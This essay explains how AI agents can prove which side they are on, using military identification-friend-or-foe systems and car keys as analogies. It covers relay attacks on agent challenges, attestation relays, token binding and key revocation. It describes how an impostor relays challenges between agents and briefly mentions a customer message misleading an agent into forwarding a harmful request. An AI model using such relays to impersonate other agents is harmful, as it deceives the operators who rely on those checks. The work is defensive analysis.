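Anderson concludes that cryptography alone can't fix this. At least two manufacturers added a motion sensor so that the key works only while it is moving, but a friend of his was locked out after she left her key on the car seat while carrying her child indoors. His residents' association recommends keeping keys in a biscuit tin. He considers ultra-wideband radio the proper remedy. It uses very short pulses to measure the distance between key and car to within 10 centimetres at ranges of up to 150 metres, which requires timing the round trip to within about two-thirds of a nanosecond. The first chip came out in 2019.

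### What agents can use instead of distance

Distance is useful to an interrogator because the radar gives it an independent position to compare with the answer. A software agent has no radar position, so the questioner has only a network connection. Delays on the internet vary by tens of milliseconds, and each millisecond corresponds to 93 miles. Even a perfect measurement would prove little, because an operator's own agents may be running on three continents and an impostor can rent a server in the same data centre as one of them.

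The relay works just as well on agents. Suppose an impostor contacts a manufacturer's stock-checking agent and claims to be its order-reading agent. The stock agent sends a random challenge. The impostor then connects to the real order agent, poses as a new business partner who wants to check the order agent's identity, and forwards the same challenge. The order agent signs it and attaches its certificate. The impostor passes both back to the stock agent, which has no reason to doubt them because the signature is fresh and genuine.

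Designers prevent this by having the order agent sign more than the challenge. The signature can also cover the connection the challenge arrived on, the answer's intended recipient, or the request the answer is meant to support.

Channel binding means making the signature cover the connection as well as the challenge. When two programs open a connection with TLS, they agree on new secret keys, and each can use them to compute a value that is, for practical purposes, unique to that connection. Here the order agent and the stock agent are each connected to the impostor, over separate connections with different keys. The order agent signs the challenge together with the value for its connection. The signature is valid, but the stock agent refuses because the signed value doesn't match the value for its own connection. The impostor can't change the value without invalidating the signature.

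Many programs log in once and receive a token, a signed pass that they show with each later request instead of answering a new challenge. Most are bearer tokens, and anyone who intercepts a bearer token can use it (WorkOS, *Sender-constrained tokens*, 2026). The fixed codes of early IFF had the same weakness, although bearer tokens usually expire sooner.

Two internet standards bind a token to its holder. A third, Token Binding, was not widely adopted. Under RFC 8705, the login server puts a fingerprint of the client's certificate into the token. The client must connect by mutual TLS, in which both sides present certificates and prove that they hold the matching private keys. The recipient compares the fingerprint in the token with the certificate the client presented. A thief who has copied the token can't connect with that certificate without the client's private key.

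RFC 9449, *OAuth DPoP* (Fett, 2023), does a similar job without client certificates. The login server binds the token to the client's key pair, and the client proves with each request that it has the private key by signing a short statement that contains the request's web address and type, the time and a nonce. If an impostor lures the order agent to the wrong address, the agent signs that address, and the stock agent will reject the statement. According to the standard, this gives only "some assurance" that the client has the private key. Somebody who briefly controls the client can have it sign statements for later use, unless the server requires a nonce of its own. The signature also doesn't cover the body of the request, so it doesn't show that the client wrote it.

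An audience field, which names a token's intended recipient, prevents a different kind of relay, in which the party that receives the token passes it on. Suppose the order agent shows a token to a supplier's agent to get a price list. If nothing in the token limits where it is valid, the supplier's agent can show it to the stock agent and pose as the order agent.

NIST (2026) and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published final guidelines on protecting tokens on 15 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA and NIST Issue Guidance to Protect Cloud Identity Tokens*, reports that systems must reject any token without an explicit audience field. Tokens should be valid for no more than an hour. The guidelines cover automated services as well as people, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery*, and they apply to the tokens that AI agents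 use. The guidelines are voluntary, and the two agencies are still writing others on the wider risks of giving agents access.

The draft of that guidance, NIST's *Protecting Tokens and Assertions* (2025), also recommended proof of possession, using either a device-specific key pair or mutual TLS. It suggested channel binding where neither is achievable. The draft called for cloud providers to offer such protections and for customers to use them where possible, a weaker provision than its mandatory rule on audience fields.

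Requests need the same care as recipients, because a friend may not understand what it is signing. Anderson gives the example of a criminal porn site that asks visitors to prove their age by signing a random-looking number. The number is a coin dealer's request to approve the purchase of ten gold coins, so when a visitor signs it, the criminals collect the gold. In the 1990s, international standards contained this kind of flaw, which let an attacker use the procedure for proving identity to obtain a signature on a document. Anderson's own banks reduce the danger by making him compute a code from each new payee's account number, but they use only the last four digits because customers make mistakes with longer numbers. An agent's software can compute the code from the whole request, because nobody has to type it in.

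All of these bindings depend on the recipient to check them. InfoQ's *Server-Side DPoP and Token Exchange in Spring Security 7* warns that programs built with Spring Security, a widely used login toolkit, can silently stop enforcing RFC 9449 after an upgrade to version 7.1, until a developer adds a particular instruction. Honest clients would still get in, so a developer would have to test with a stolen token to notice the fault.

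### Relaying an attestation

An attacker can relay an attestation like any other signed answer to a challenge, even though the attestation describes the machine at the other end and not just its key.

*Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform* (Parno, 2008) calls this problem the cuckoo attack, after the bird that replaces other birds' eggs with its own. Alice wants to know whether her computer is free of malware, so she asks its security chip for a signed report of the software that has started. Malware on the computer intercepts the request and forwards it to a second machine, which the attacker owns. That machine has a genuine chip, which truthfully reports that the machine is running clean software. Alice checks the signature, sees that it comes from a genuine chip, and types her password into the infected computer. The manufacturer's certificate proves only that the signing key belongs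 to some genuine chip, but Alice needed to know that it belonged to the chip in her own computer.

Disconnecting the computer from the network doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker who physically possesses a chip can extract its private key and give it to the malware in advance. Distance bounding didn't work either, because the chips of the time took half a second or more to produce a signature, long enough for light to circle the earth about four times.

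Parno also wrote out Alice's reasoning in formal logic and derived the contradiction that her computer was both trusted and untrusted. He traced the fault to the assumption that a chip is inside a computer whenever the computer reports that it is. Even with genuine signatures, the computer is still declaring its own identity. Parno found no solution fully satisfactory, but he preferred a special socket connecting the user's own device directly to the chip or, more practically, a code printed on the computer's case that identifies the chip inside. The issuer of a certificate linking a chip to a particular machine would still have to find out which chip is in which machine.

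Remote services have no case to print a code on, so their designers have tried to combine attestation with TLS to let a client check what software is running at the other end of its connection. The software usually runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that is meant to be hidden even from the machine's owner. *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, March 2026) presents relay attacks on designs that produce the attestation during the handshake, the opening exchange in which the two sides agree on keys.

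*Intra-handshake Attestation Considered Harmful* (2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, examines seven ways of linking an attestation to a handshake. They use the client's nonces, the server's public key, a value from early in the handshake, or some combination of these. An analysis using ProVerif, a program that analyses mathematical models of protocols, showed that all seven allow relays, in which an attacker makes a client accept evidence from a different machine. The combination of a client's nonce and the server's public key appeared in products from Edgeless Systems and Cocos AI and in a specification from Meta.

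In *Beyond the Identity Crisis*, Oina and Miladinovic confirm the problem for Cocos AI, whose evidence depended on the server's public key but not on the individual TLS session. They report that a new design fixes it. *TEE Anchor* (2026) rightly describes attestations bound only to a nonce as weak, but it counts those bound to the server's certificate as robust. The Cocos case suggests that this may not be enough, because many connections can use the same certificate.

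In *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, the company Anjuna accepts the finding but disputes the conclusion that attestation is broken. It attributes the flaw to one way of constructing the protocol, not to the hardware. Anjuna has a commercial interest in saying so, but the research supports the distinction. Sardar (2026) proposes requesting an attestation over the connection after the handshake is complete, when both sides have secrets that the attestation can cover. An August 2026 version of the IETF draft says more cautiously that attestation after the handshake "may prevent relay attacks".

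Other recent designs try to establish that two things happened on the same machine. In *PRA-TLS* (2026), the protected program that receives the question and the component that produces the evidence each derive a secret key from the machine they run on, and one encrypts the nonce while the other decrypts it. If an attacker has sent the question to another machine, the keys differ and decryption fails. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses an attacker who reads a client's messages and passes them on to the real service, so that the client gets correct replies and notices nothing. The system attests that the server's temporary key for that connection came from inside the protected environment, and it holds back outgoing data until the check succeeds.

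These checks do for software roughly what time of flight does for aircraft. They can show that the answer came from the machine at the other end of the connection, but not whose machine it is. *TEE Anchor* addresses this by adding an organisation's endorsement of its own machines, so the result depends on how carefully the organisation keeps track of them.

### When a real member helps

In the relays so far, the friend who supplied the answer didn't know what it was for. A friend might also help an outsider on purpose. Cryptographers who work on distance bounding call this terrorist fraud, and Brands and Chaum's protocol did not prevent it. A card's owner could prepare an accomplice at the cash machine to answer the rapid questions, then sign the record from far away.

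Bussard and Bagga (2004), in *Distance-Bounding Proof of Knowledge Protocols to Avoid Terrorist Fraud Attacks*, tried to deter such help. Under their design, an owner who gives an accomplice enough information to answer in time also gives away the private key, so the accomplice could then impersonate the owner at any time. An owner who wants to help only once would presumably not accept that. The design has less effect on a member that has changed sides, or on an agent whose operator can replace its key in seconds.

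A member agent can speak for an outsider without sharing its key. It can open the connection itself, give its own name, sign the right channel value and then relay the outsider's messages. Channel binding succeeds because there is only one connection to the questioner. A token bound to the member's key also succeeds, since the member is there to use the key. Attestation may correctly show that the member is running approved software. The third premise is true, because the answer came from the party that received the question. The fifth premise, that the member is acting for its own side, is false.

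Air forces have some protection that agents lack. A traitor in an Impala over Angola could answer every challenge the MIGs passed on, but the radar would still show a MIG over Namibia, and the timing would be wrong. The stock agent receives only messages, and it can't tell whether the order agent wrote a message or forwarded it.

An operator also cannot simply forbid agents to pass things on. The manufacturer's order agent exists to take in text from outsiders and act on it, and much of what it legitimately sends to the stock agent starts with a customer. A customer's message may also mislead it into passing on a harmful request. Signatures that cover the recipient and the request at least give the stock agent a record of which member signed each request, and the manufacturer can use this record to decide whose certificate to cancel.

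## What counts as the same side, and who holds the keys

The stock agent can tell from the manufacturer's certificate that the order agent belongs to the manufacturer. Another issuer could give the same agent an equally genuine certificate for something else, such as which company trained its model. Nobody can test the fourth premise, that only authorised members hold the keys, without first deciding which group they are members of.

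### Four meanings of "same side"

Two agents can be on the same side in at least four senses:

- They run the same model if they use identical weights, the numbers that a developer sets by training.
- They have the same developer if one organisation trained the models they run on, even if the models differ.
- They have the same operator if one person or organisation runs both agents.
- They belong to the same authorised pool if one authority has admitted both to work together.

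Agents that run the same model also share a developer, but otherwise none of these claims follows from another. They come apart in some quite ordinary cases:

| Pair of agents | Same model | Same developer | Same operator | Same pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents of two rival firms that use one model | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| One firm's agents, on models from different developers | No | No | Yes | If the firm admits both |
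| A firm's agent and a stranger's copy of the same open weights | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A firm's agent and a contractor's agent admitted for one task | Perhaps | Perhaps | No | For that task |

Suppose two construction firms are bidding for the same contract and their agents run on the same model. A credential that certified only the model would be valid for both agents. If one agent took the other's credential as proof that they were on the same side, it might reveal its firm's price to a competitor.

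The US Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There* (1993) described the same difficulty with weapons. During the Cold War, a weapon's type showed which side it was on. Afterwards, enemies and allies might own the same weapons, so recognising the type helped less. An agent that knows only a stranger's model is in much the same position as a gunner who knows only an aircraft's type. The model can still matter for other reasons. Two copies of a model probably share blind spots, so a firm that wants a second opinion on a large payment may prefer an agent that runs on a different one.

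The manufacturer has the opposite problem. Its three agents run on models from three developers, so they would fail a check for a shared developer but pass a check for a credential issued by the manufacturer. But agents with the same operator don't always serve the same interests. An accountancy firm may run agents for two clients who are suing each other. It has to keep their files apart, so it would need a separate credential for each client's work.

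Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. A stranger's copy is then exactly the same model, at least until the stranger trains it further, and the developer doesn't know who is running it. Hiding a secret key in the weights wouldn't help, because everyone who downloaded them would get the key too. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), an early proposal for labelling AI systems, left this problem to later work. It proposed that deployers, the organisations that run AI systems for users, give an ID to each instance, which is roughly a single chat session. For people who run a model themselves, it suggested a service like Let's Encrypt, which issues website certificates automatically. Such a service could give the stranger's agent a lasting name, but it would do the same for anyone who applied, so the name wouldn't show whose side the agent was on.

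Pool membership is the only one of the four claims that fits a contractor's agent. Suppose the manufacturer hires a contractor to check a year's invoices, and the contractor assigns an agent to the job. The contractor may also work for the manufacturer's competitors, so the agent's membership should cover only those invoices and end when the job does. A credential can list the agent's public key, the task, the files and an expiry date, but another agent that checked only the credential's signature might give the contractor's agent access to the payroll as well. The contractor may also start more copies of its agent to finish sooner, and the manufacturer has to decide whether each copy must be admitted separately.

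A pool is the most flexible arrangement because its authority can choose any rule for admission. A developer could set one up for the agents it hosts, and an operator could for the agents it runs. Military IFF works this way too, with an air force giving keys to the aircraft it wants to protect, regardless of manufacturer.

### Neutrals and coalitions

Anderson's *Protocols* lists neutrals and multinational coalitions among the problems IFF designers face. No air force would give a military key to a neutral airliner near a war zone, so the airliner can't answer an encrypted question, and the system classes it as unknown, along with enemy bombers. The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, described a trade-off between attacking a dangerous enemy and sparing friends and neutrals. Better cryptography doesn't ease that trade-off for neutrals, because they have no key.

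A company's agents constantly deal with neutrals, such as customers, suppliers, banks and tax offices. These are outside the company's pool, but few are enemies. A purchasing agent that treated every outsider as hostile couldn't buy anything. For agents, a membership check is therefore mostly useful for deciding who gets access that outsiders don't have.

Allies are harder to deal with because they need some of that access but belong to another organisation. The Office of Technology Assessment expected future alliances to be more improvised, like the 1991 Persian Gulf War coalition, making it harder to plan and share identification technology. It warned that a system too sensitive to give to allies would be of limited use.

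*Electronic and Information Warfare* reports that incompatible US and allied equipment in Iraq caused a significant number of "blue-on-blue" incidents, in which forces attacked their own side. The hardest obstacles to compatibility were political. NATO members argued for two decades. The United States wanted an expensive, advanced system, while European countries wanted something simpler that they could build themselves, perhaps by tracking units through normal command channels. Tracking would have required countries to share their units' positions, and the United States refused to release its own. Allied forces in Iraq and Afghanistan painted large coloured patches on the roofs of their vehicles, but US aircraft still killed a number of allied servicemen. Anderson concluded in 2020 that countries had made no real progress on interoperability since the Cold War. This seems too harsh for aircraft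 and ships, since NATO had adopted Mode 5 by then, but it fits the ground forces in his examples.

Public-key certificates would let the manufacturer's and a supplier's agents recognise each other without the two firms sharing a secret that either might lose. Each firm gives the other the public key used to check its certificates, and either can end the arrangement by deleting the other's key. They still have to agree on what a member of one pool may do in the other. Each also relies on the other to admit agents carefully. If the supplier certifies its own subcontractors, the manufacturer may end up trusting firms it has never heard of.

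A more cautious organisation can share results instead. Allied forces can benefit from another country's IFF without having the equipment if they can read its identifications on a shared network. Similarly, the manufacturer could run a service that the supplier's agents use to check whether a particular agent is a member. The manufacturer would then learn which agents the supplier was dealing with.

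### Which model is running, if any

Whichever agents are in the pool, a valid answer shows only that the responder controls a member's key. It doesn't show which model is running, or whether one is running at all. Xu and Li (2026), in *Proof-of-Agentness*, point out that a simple script can use an authenticated agent's identity, much as a program can log in to a person's account.

Their reading test is meant for websites that welcome agents but want to keep out scripts, which can submit junk in bulk at almost no cost. It is modelled on the CAPTCHA puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs. The website's software picks a template for a long report, fills in names and figures at random, and works out the correct answer from those figures. The visitor sees only the finished report and a question about it. In one example, a 624-word laboratory report lists measurements for six substances,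 includes many irrelevant numbers and withdraws an early conclusion. The question is which of two receptors had the higher IC50, a measure of how much of a substance it takes to halve a biological activity. The answer depends on two figures, 0.14 and 8.35.

Xu and Li put the same 100 questions to eight language models and two scripts. The questions came from five fields, including financial markets and food safety. The models scored 96.5% overall, ranging from 85% to 100%, with median times of 1.4 to 6.1 seconds. In two of their 28 failures, a safety filter stopped Claude Haiku 5.5 from answering a question about food safety. The script that looked for answers close to words from the question scored 21%, and the other, which searched for fixed patterns of words, scored 4%. The models used an average of 1,647 tokens per question (tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes).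 The website took about a third of a millisecond to make and check each question.

A single question is weak evidence, since the better script would pass about one time in five. If a website required correct answers to three questions, that script would pass about 0.9% of the time, and an average model about 90%.

The test has other weaknesses that more questions wouldn't fix. The scripts were simple, and a programmer who had collected enough questions to reconstruct the templates could write a far better script. Xu and Li therefore recommend keeping the templates secret and replacing them periodically. They also acknowledge that a visitor can pass the test with a model and then hand over to a script. An enemy can also pass without any such switch, by using a model throughout. Models from DeepSeek, Anthropic and Google all did well, so a pass shows that some model took part, but not which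 one or whom it was working for.

Xu and Li propose combining this test with other evidence in an "AgentScore" from 0 to 100. A visitor gets 100 either for passing the test or for presenting a verified declaration that it is an agent. The two count equally, although by Xu and Li's own argument a script could present a genuine declaration. Without either, the score depends on the visitor's clicks, scrolling and timing. In a small trial on a shopping site, four statistical classifiers sorted people, scripts and agents correctly 95.8% of the time on average. They recognised every human visit and only confused scripts with agents.

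Attestation can come closer to identifying the model, depending on what software it covers. SPIFFE, for example, is a standard for identifying programs in data centres. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) notes that it attests which machine or container (a program packaged with the files it needs) is running, but not which model weights. An approved container could therefore load an unapproved model.

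An attestation covers the model only if it includes a fingerprint of the weights as well as of the program that loads them. The checker can compare this fingerprint with one the developer has published. A match is strong evidence of which model is running, and so of who developed it, provided the chip is genuine and nobody has relayed the statement from another machine. But the fingerprint doesn't cover the agent's instructions, so the rival construction firms' agents would have the same fingerprint.

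The comparison also can't distinguish a slightly adjusted model from a different one, because the whole fingerprint changes even if an operator trains the model only a little further for its own work. Chan and colleagues proposed giving the adjusted system a new ID that links to the original's. Somebody would have to vouch for that link, since the fingerprints alone don't show it.

Many operators never have the model's weights. Their software sends text to a developer's servers and gets the model's reply, so an attestation of the operator's machine would cover only the software that sends the text. The company hosting the model is better placed to say what it is running, and Chan and colleagues wanted such companies to issue the IDs. Even if IDs are signed, somebody could attach a genuine ID to a different agent, which Chan and colleagues called instance spoofing. To prevent this, they suggested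 binding the ID to each piece of output, as existing standards do with statements about where media came from.

A published fingerprint proves little if nobody checks it against the running model. Ramil and colleagues criticise an earlier scheme that lists the fingerprint in an agent's profile and relies on an outside issuer to vouch for it, because an attacker who controlled the issuer could vouch for a substitute. Their own scheme leaves out trusted hardware so that it can run on more machines, so it has to detect a substitute by checking whether the agent's behaviour still fits the registered model. This is less direct evidence than a chip's signed fingerprint.

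Keys are better suited to showing which operator or pool an agent belongs to, because the operator or the pool's authority decides who gets one. How good they are as evidence depends on whether they stay where the issuer put them.

### One key for the pool, or one for each member

The simplest arrangement is to give every member the same key. Suppose a pool has 1,000 agents, and each has a 0.01% chance per day of losing its key to a thief, independently of the others. The chance that a particular agent keeps its key safe for a day is 0.9999, and all 1,000 must do so for a shared key to stay secret. The daily chance of losing the shared key is therefore

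1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

or 9.5%. Over 30 days, it rises to 95%.

If each agent has its own key, the chance that a thief gets at least one of them is still 9.5% a day, but the thief can pose only as the agent whose key was stolen. The operator can cancel that key and leave the other 999 alone. With a shared key, the thief could pose as any of the 1,000 agents, and the operator would have to replace the key in all of them.

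Individual keys don't make the fourth premise true. On these figures the pool would lose about three keys a month, and each would pass a check that only tested for valid membership. Individual keys help most when members have different permissions, so that a thief with the stock agent's key can read stock levels but can't pay suppliers.

The 1,000 copies of one program may also not fail independently. A single flaw might expose every key at once, and individual keys would then be no safer than a shared one. An operator can reduce this risk by keeping the keys in chips that use them without revealing them.

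A key can also be shared within a group smaller than the whole side. In Link 16, a NATO data network for military radios, all users have the code that determines how signals hop between frequencies, but each circuit has its own code for spreading the signal. *Electronic and Information Warfare* explains that an enemy who captured a radio and extracted its spreading code could jam only one 10-megahertz band, not the full 255 megahertz. An operator could similarly divide 1,000 agents into 20 groups of 50 and give each group its own key, so that one stolen key would expose only 50 agents.

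Nor does an operator have to store 1,000 separate secrets. In the parking-garage system that *Protocols* describes, the garage derives each token's key from one master key. If *T* is the token's serial number and *K*ₘ is the master key, the token's own key is

*K*ₜ = {*T*}*K*ₘ

or the serial number encrypted under the master key. The token stores only *K*ₜ. When it sends its serial number, the garage repeats the calculation to get the same key and uses it to check the rest of the message. A thief who drills into a token and extracts its key can copy that token, but can't work out the master key or any other token's key.

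The garage has to guard the master key, which is manageable because only the garage does the checking. In a pool where every agent checks every other, each would need the master key, and a thief who took it from one agent could compute the keys of all 1,000. The daily chance of a thief getting every key would again be 9.5%. Such a pool needs either a central checking service or digital signatures, which members can check with public keys.

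A derived key is also only as secure as the method used to derive it. Some cars' keys were made by combining the serial number and the master key with exclusive-or, an operation on binary digits that undoes itself when repeated. If the serial number is 0110 and the master key is 1011, the car's key is 1101, and combining 1101 with 0110 gives 1011 again. A thief could rent one car, recover its key, and use it to work out the master key and then the key to any other car of that type. Short serial numbers also limit how many different keys there can be. A manufacturer that derives 128-bit keys from 16-bit serial numbers can issue at most 65,536 of them, no more than the number of codes in the early remote controls.

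Volkswagen made a more basic mistake. According to *Protocols*, a number of its systems relied on a fixed master key for millions of cars at a time. Until 2009 they used a cipher called AUT64. Volkswagen then moved to a stronger cipher, XTEA, but kept using global master keys, which were found in 23 Volkswagen-Audi group models made up to 2016. Anderson calls it an "egregious error" to put universal keys in cars without even using proper tamper-resistant chips.

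He accepts that some equipment needs a universal key. A cardiologist may have to adjust the pacemaker of any patient who walks in, even if the network is down, so the manufacturer puts the same key in all its equipment. An operator may similarly want one command that stops all its agents in an emergency. Signatures make this possible without a shared secret, because only the operator needs the private key.

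### Capture and revocation

An air force usually knows when it has lost an aircraft and can then change its keys. But someone can copy an AI agent's key without disrupting the agent, so the operator may never notice.

Operators can also spread keys by accident. If an operator saves an agent with its key inside and starts ten copies, all ten hold the same key, and nobody can tell from an answer which copy gave it. Chan and colleagues suggested that when a conversation branches, each branch should get its own ID, linked to the original's. The same rule would suit keys. The host machine could give each copy a new key when it starts and leave the old one out of the saved file.

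A captured key is useful only while it remains valid. A Mode 4 key was valid for a day, but a modern unit stores three months of keys, which would be more useful to a captor who could decrypt them. A pool of 1,000 agents that share one key can also change it every day, but changing the key is the only way to expel a single member. The other 999 then need the new key, and the pool will no longer recognize any agent that misses the change.

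Individual certificates are easier to cancel. The issuer can publish a list of cancelled certificates, answer queries about particular ones, or issue certificates that soon expire. A list may be out of date by the time an agent consults it, and queries work only while the agent can reach the issuer. An agent on a jammed battlefield network may be unable to get a recent list or query the issuer.

Cancelling trust was a problem long before AI agents. In 1978, Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a method by which a trusted server, Sam, introduces two parties, Alice and Bob. Sam gives Alice a new key for talking to Bob, together with a copy that only Bob can read, and Alice passes the copy on. Bob can't tell whether Sam made the key today or a year ago. If Alice's employer dismisses her, Sam needs a list of everyone he has introduced her to so that he can warn them. Anderson points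 out that such records would grow forever unless names expired.

Kerberos, a widely used login system derived from this method, gives each introduction a time of issue and a lifetime. Bob can then reject an old introduction without asking Sam, though he has to trust his clock. Some experts think the 1978 method is simply wrong. Others, with whom Anderson has some sympathy, say its assumptions are out of date. Needham and Schroeder assumed that attackers came from outside and that all members behaved themselves, and neither assumption is safe for a pool of agents.

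Short lifetimes reduce the number of stolen credentials that still work. In the pool of 1,000 agents, a thief gets a key about once every ten days. If each stolen key keeps working for 30 days before anyone notices, thieves have about three usable keys at any time. If credentials expire after an hour, the limit in the American token guidelines, thieves have a working credential less than 0.5% of the time.

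This assumes that a thief can't renew a stolen credential. An agent that gets a new credential every hour has to prove each time that it is entitled to one, and if it does so with a long-lasting key, the thief will steal that key instead. The pool also depends heavily on the issuer, which would have to produce 24,000 credentials a day. If the issuer stopped working for more than an hour, the 1,000 members could no longer authenticate one another.

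Cancelling a credential at one service may not affect others. Chan and colleagues noted that a service can revoke a malfunctioning agent's access token, but the agent can still go to new services, which cannot tell that it is the same agent. A common issuer solves this only for the services that check with that issuer.

Replacing lost keys creates another vulnerability, because an impostor can pose as a member that has lost its key. Anderson's test for a car is to try to buy a spare key. If a local garage will sell one cheaply, locksmith companies have worked out how to copy the car's keys, and the car is vulnerable. To get a spare for his 2012 Mercedes, he had to pay over £200, show his passport and the car's log book, let a mechanic photograph the chassis number, and wait a week. An agent that restarts several times a day can't wait a week, so its issuer has to decide automatically whether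 to give it a new key. The issuer may rely on the host machine to identify the agent it has just started, but then anyone who controls that machine can create new members.

The most valuable keys are the issuer's. In Kerberos, the server shares a key with each member, and Anderson notes that police with a warrant could make its operator hand those keys over. With signatures, members can generate their own private keys and never show them to the issuer. A thief who stole the issuer's signing key still wouldn't have any member's private key, but could certify an impostor as a new member, and the other agents would accept it.

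## What answering a challenge gives away

Even when only authorized parties hold the keys, answering a challenge gives away information. Anyone with a suitable receiver can pick up an aircraft's reply from many miles away. In the Second World War, both sides learned to trigger the enemy's IFF sets and track the aircraft that answered. An AI agent that proves whose it is may similarly reveal more about its user or employer than the questioner needs to know.

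### Why a reply carries further than an echo

A radar detects an aircraft from the small part of its own pulse that bounces back. The pulse weakens with the square of the distance on the way out, and the echo weakens in the same way on the return trip. A transponder sends a new signal, which only has to survive one trip. At a distance *r*, the strengths of the two signals at the radar are therefore proportional to

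echo: 1/*r*⁴  reply: 1/*r*²

If the aircraft is twice as far away, the echo is a sixteenth as strong, but the reply is still a quarter as strong.

The reply also starts out much stronger than a radar echo. Suppose a radar sends a 100-kilowatt pulse, its antenna concentrates the pulse a hundredfold, and an aircraft 60 miles away scatters the power that falls on 20 square metres. The echo starts out at less than two thousandths of a watt. The German FuG 25a transponder transmitted about 400 watts, over 200,000 times as much. Range increased far less than this suggests, because the challenge still had to be strong enough at the aircraft to trigger the transponder, and the curve of the earth blocks signals from distant aircraft.

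### How both sides used the enemy's transponders

In January 1944, Allied codebreakers learned from Enigma messages that the Germans were tracking Allied bombers at twice the normal radar range. According to *Protocols*, the Germans did this by interrogating the bombers' identification friend-or-foe (IFF), a danger the designers of the early systems had not anticipated.

*German Sigint Success in World War II*, an extract from a post-war US Army report, describes how the Germans learned to do this. Near the end of 1940, their intercept stations on the Channel coast picked up a signal from an unknown device. They soon learned its purpose from radio traffic and prisoners' statements, but an intact set was harder to get because a rough landing often set off the explosive charge inside. They got one when a British fighter pilot landed at a German airfield in Normandy, mistaking it for his home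 base.

The Germans first tried to build a transmitter that would trigger Allied IFF sets, with negligible results. They later succeeded by accident. To escape Allied jamming, they developed a radar called Dora Insel that used the same frequency range as Allied radars, and its pulses also triggered the IFF sets. The replies appeared on the screen as a blip that operators called the *Flamme*, or flame. They ignored it at first, but once they understood it, they could follow aircraft at almost double the range.

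The replies also showed what the aircraft were doing. German operators numbered the different identification patterns and used them to tell units apart. In Italy, they learned to distinguish a British bomber group from a transport group that dropped supplies to partisans. Both groups had kept such good radio discipline that the Germans had struggled to identify them. Now the Germans could predict the strength and course of a bombing raid, and they could follow the transports to the partisans' drop zones and gathering areas.

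The British did much the same to the FuG 25a. Rennie Whitehead, who led the design of the Mark III transponder, describes one operation in *Memoirs of a Boffin*. The Germans were attacking British cities at night with about 60 bombers at a time, but only about six, the pathfinders, navigated to the target and marked it with flares. Controllers in France guided the pathfinders by triggering their FuG 25a sets from two radar stations and measuring the distance from each. The RAF couldn't tell which of the 60 blips were pathfinders.

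Whitehead, who had two captured sets, suggested tuning a radar to the FuG 25a so that the other bombers would disappear from the screen. British Mosquito fighters would carry imitation sets, with a code that no German set could send, so that controllers could see both the fighters and their targets. The first attempt achieved little because the raid went elsewhere. After the second, Whitehead heard that the fighters had destroyed every pathfinder before it could drop its flares, and that more than half of the other bombers were also lost. This is Whitehead's memory of wartime reports, and another account puts the pathfinders' losses at about half. That account also dates the raids to early 1944, while Whitehead dates them to 1943.

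Late in 1944, British night fighters began using Perfectos, a device that triggered German FuG 25a transponders and showed the direction of the reply. Martin Streetly describes it in a seminar paper published by the Royal Air Force Historical Society (2003). The first version gave poor bearings, and 169 Squadron flew with it only from 27 November to the end of December. But German night-fighter losses had risen, and German crews received orders to keep their transponders off until they were close to home. German anti-aircraft guns then shot down some tired crews who forgot to switch their transponders back on.

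Allied bombers could also switch off their IFF over enemy territory, if their crews remembered and were willing. R. V. Jones, a leading figure in British scientific intelligence, wrote reports criticising Bomber Command's use of IFF over Germany in 1943 and 1944. He recalled in a lecture to the Royal Air Force Historical Society (1987) that one of these reports got Bomber Command's commander a reprimand from the Secretary of State. Some crews believed that leaving IFF on paralysed the radar that controlled German searchlights, but Jones called this a myth. In autumn 1944 he reported that things were going well with IFF switched off, although he also credited other countermeasures and more discreet use of the bombers' own radar.

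One careless crew could give away a whole formation. If each of 300 crews remembers to switch off its IFF set 99% of the time, the chance that they all do is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. *Protocols* reports that some experts wanted to abandon IFF because of this risk. Over Germany, a bomber was more likely to be shot down by the enemy than by its own side, so a system that prevented friendly fire could still cause the loss of more aircraft than it saved.

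### Checking the question first

The secret code in the FuG 25a's reply didn't prevent any of this. The British didn't need to know whether the code was correct, because any reply at all gave them the aircraft's position. The remedy is for the transponder to check that the question comes from a friend before it answers, as the Mark XII does with its encrypted challenges. In simplified form, the exchange becomes:

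*I* → *A*: *N*, {question, *N*}*K*

*A* → *I*: {*A*, *N*}*K*

The transponder decrypts the block in the first message and checks that it contains the word "question" and the same number *N*. If not, it stays silent. Requiring the word prevents an enemy from recording somebody's answer and sending it out as a question.

An enemy without the key can't compose a valid challenge, but can record one and replay it. Because only the interrogator chooses *N*, it can tell that a response is fresh, but the aircraft can't tell a new challenge from an old one. *Protocols* notes that crews should in theory have no need to switch off a Mark XII over enemy territory, but that replayed challenges make leaving it on risky in practice.

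An aircraft could remember every question it has answered and ignore repeats, but a question recorded elsewhere would still be new to it. Changing the code frequently works better. A Mode 4 code lasts all day, so an enemy can in principle reuse a recorded question until the next change. With Mode 5, the enemy has only seconds, although that is long enough to repeat the question to other aircraft nearby.

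The aircraft could verify that a question is new by sending the interrogator a random number to encrypt. But an enemy could take a bearing on that transmission as easily as on an answer.

### What an agent's answer reveals

A software agent usually has less reason to hide its location, since a questioner needs its address to send it a message. The more sensitive information is who it works for and what they want.

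Agent identification came up repeatedly at IETF 127, a meeting of the internet standards body in San Francisco. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reflected on those discussions and asked why anyone wants to identify agents. The reasons include working out who is liable when something goes wrong, keeping out malicious requests, and offering agents a more efficient service than a web page designed for people. Websites also have a commercial interest in identifying them, because an agent that compares prices and buys the cheapest item never sees an advertisement.

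These purposes call for different information, and some don't require an identity at all. Flanagan distinguishes the software making a request from its authority to make it. A hotel that receives a booking from an agent needs to know that the agent may spend £500, but it doesn't need the name of the person who gave permission. Nor could the hotel tell from the software's name whether the agent may spend anything.

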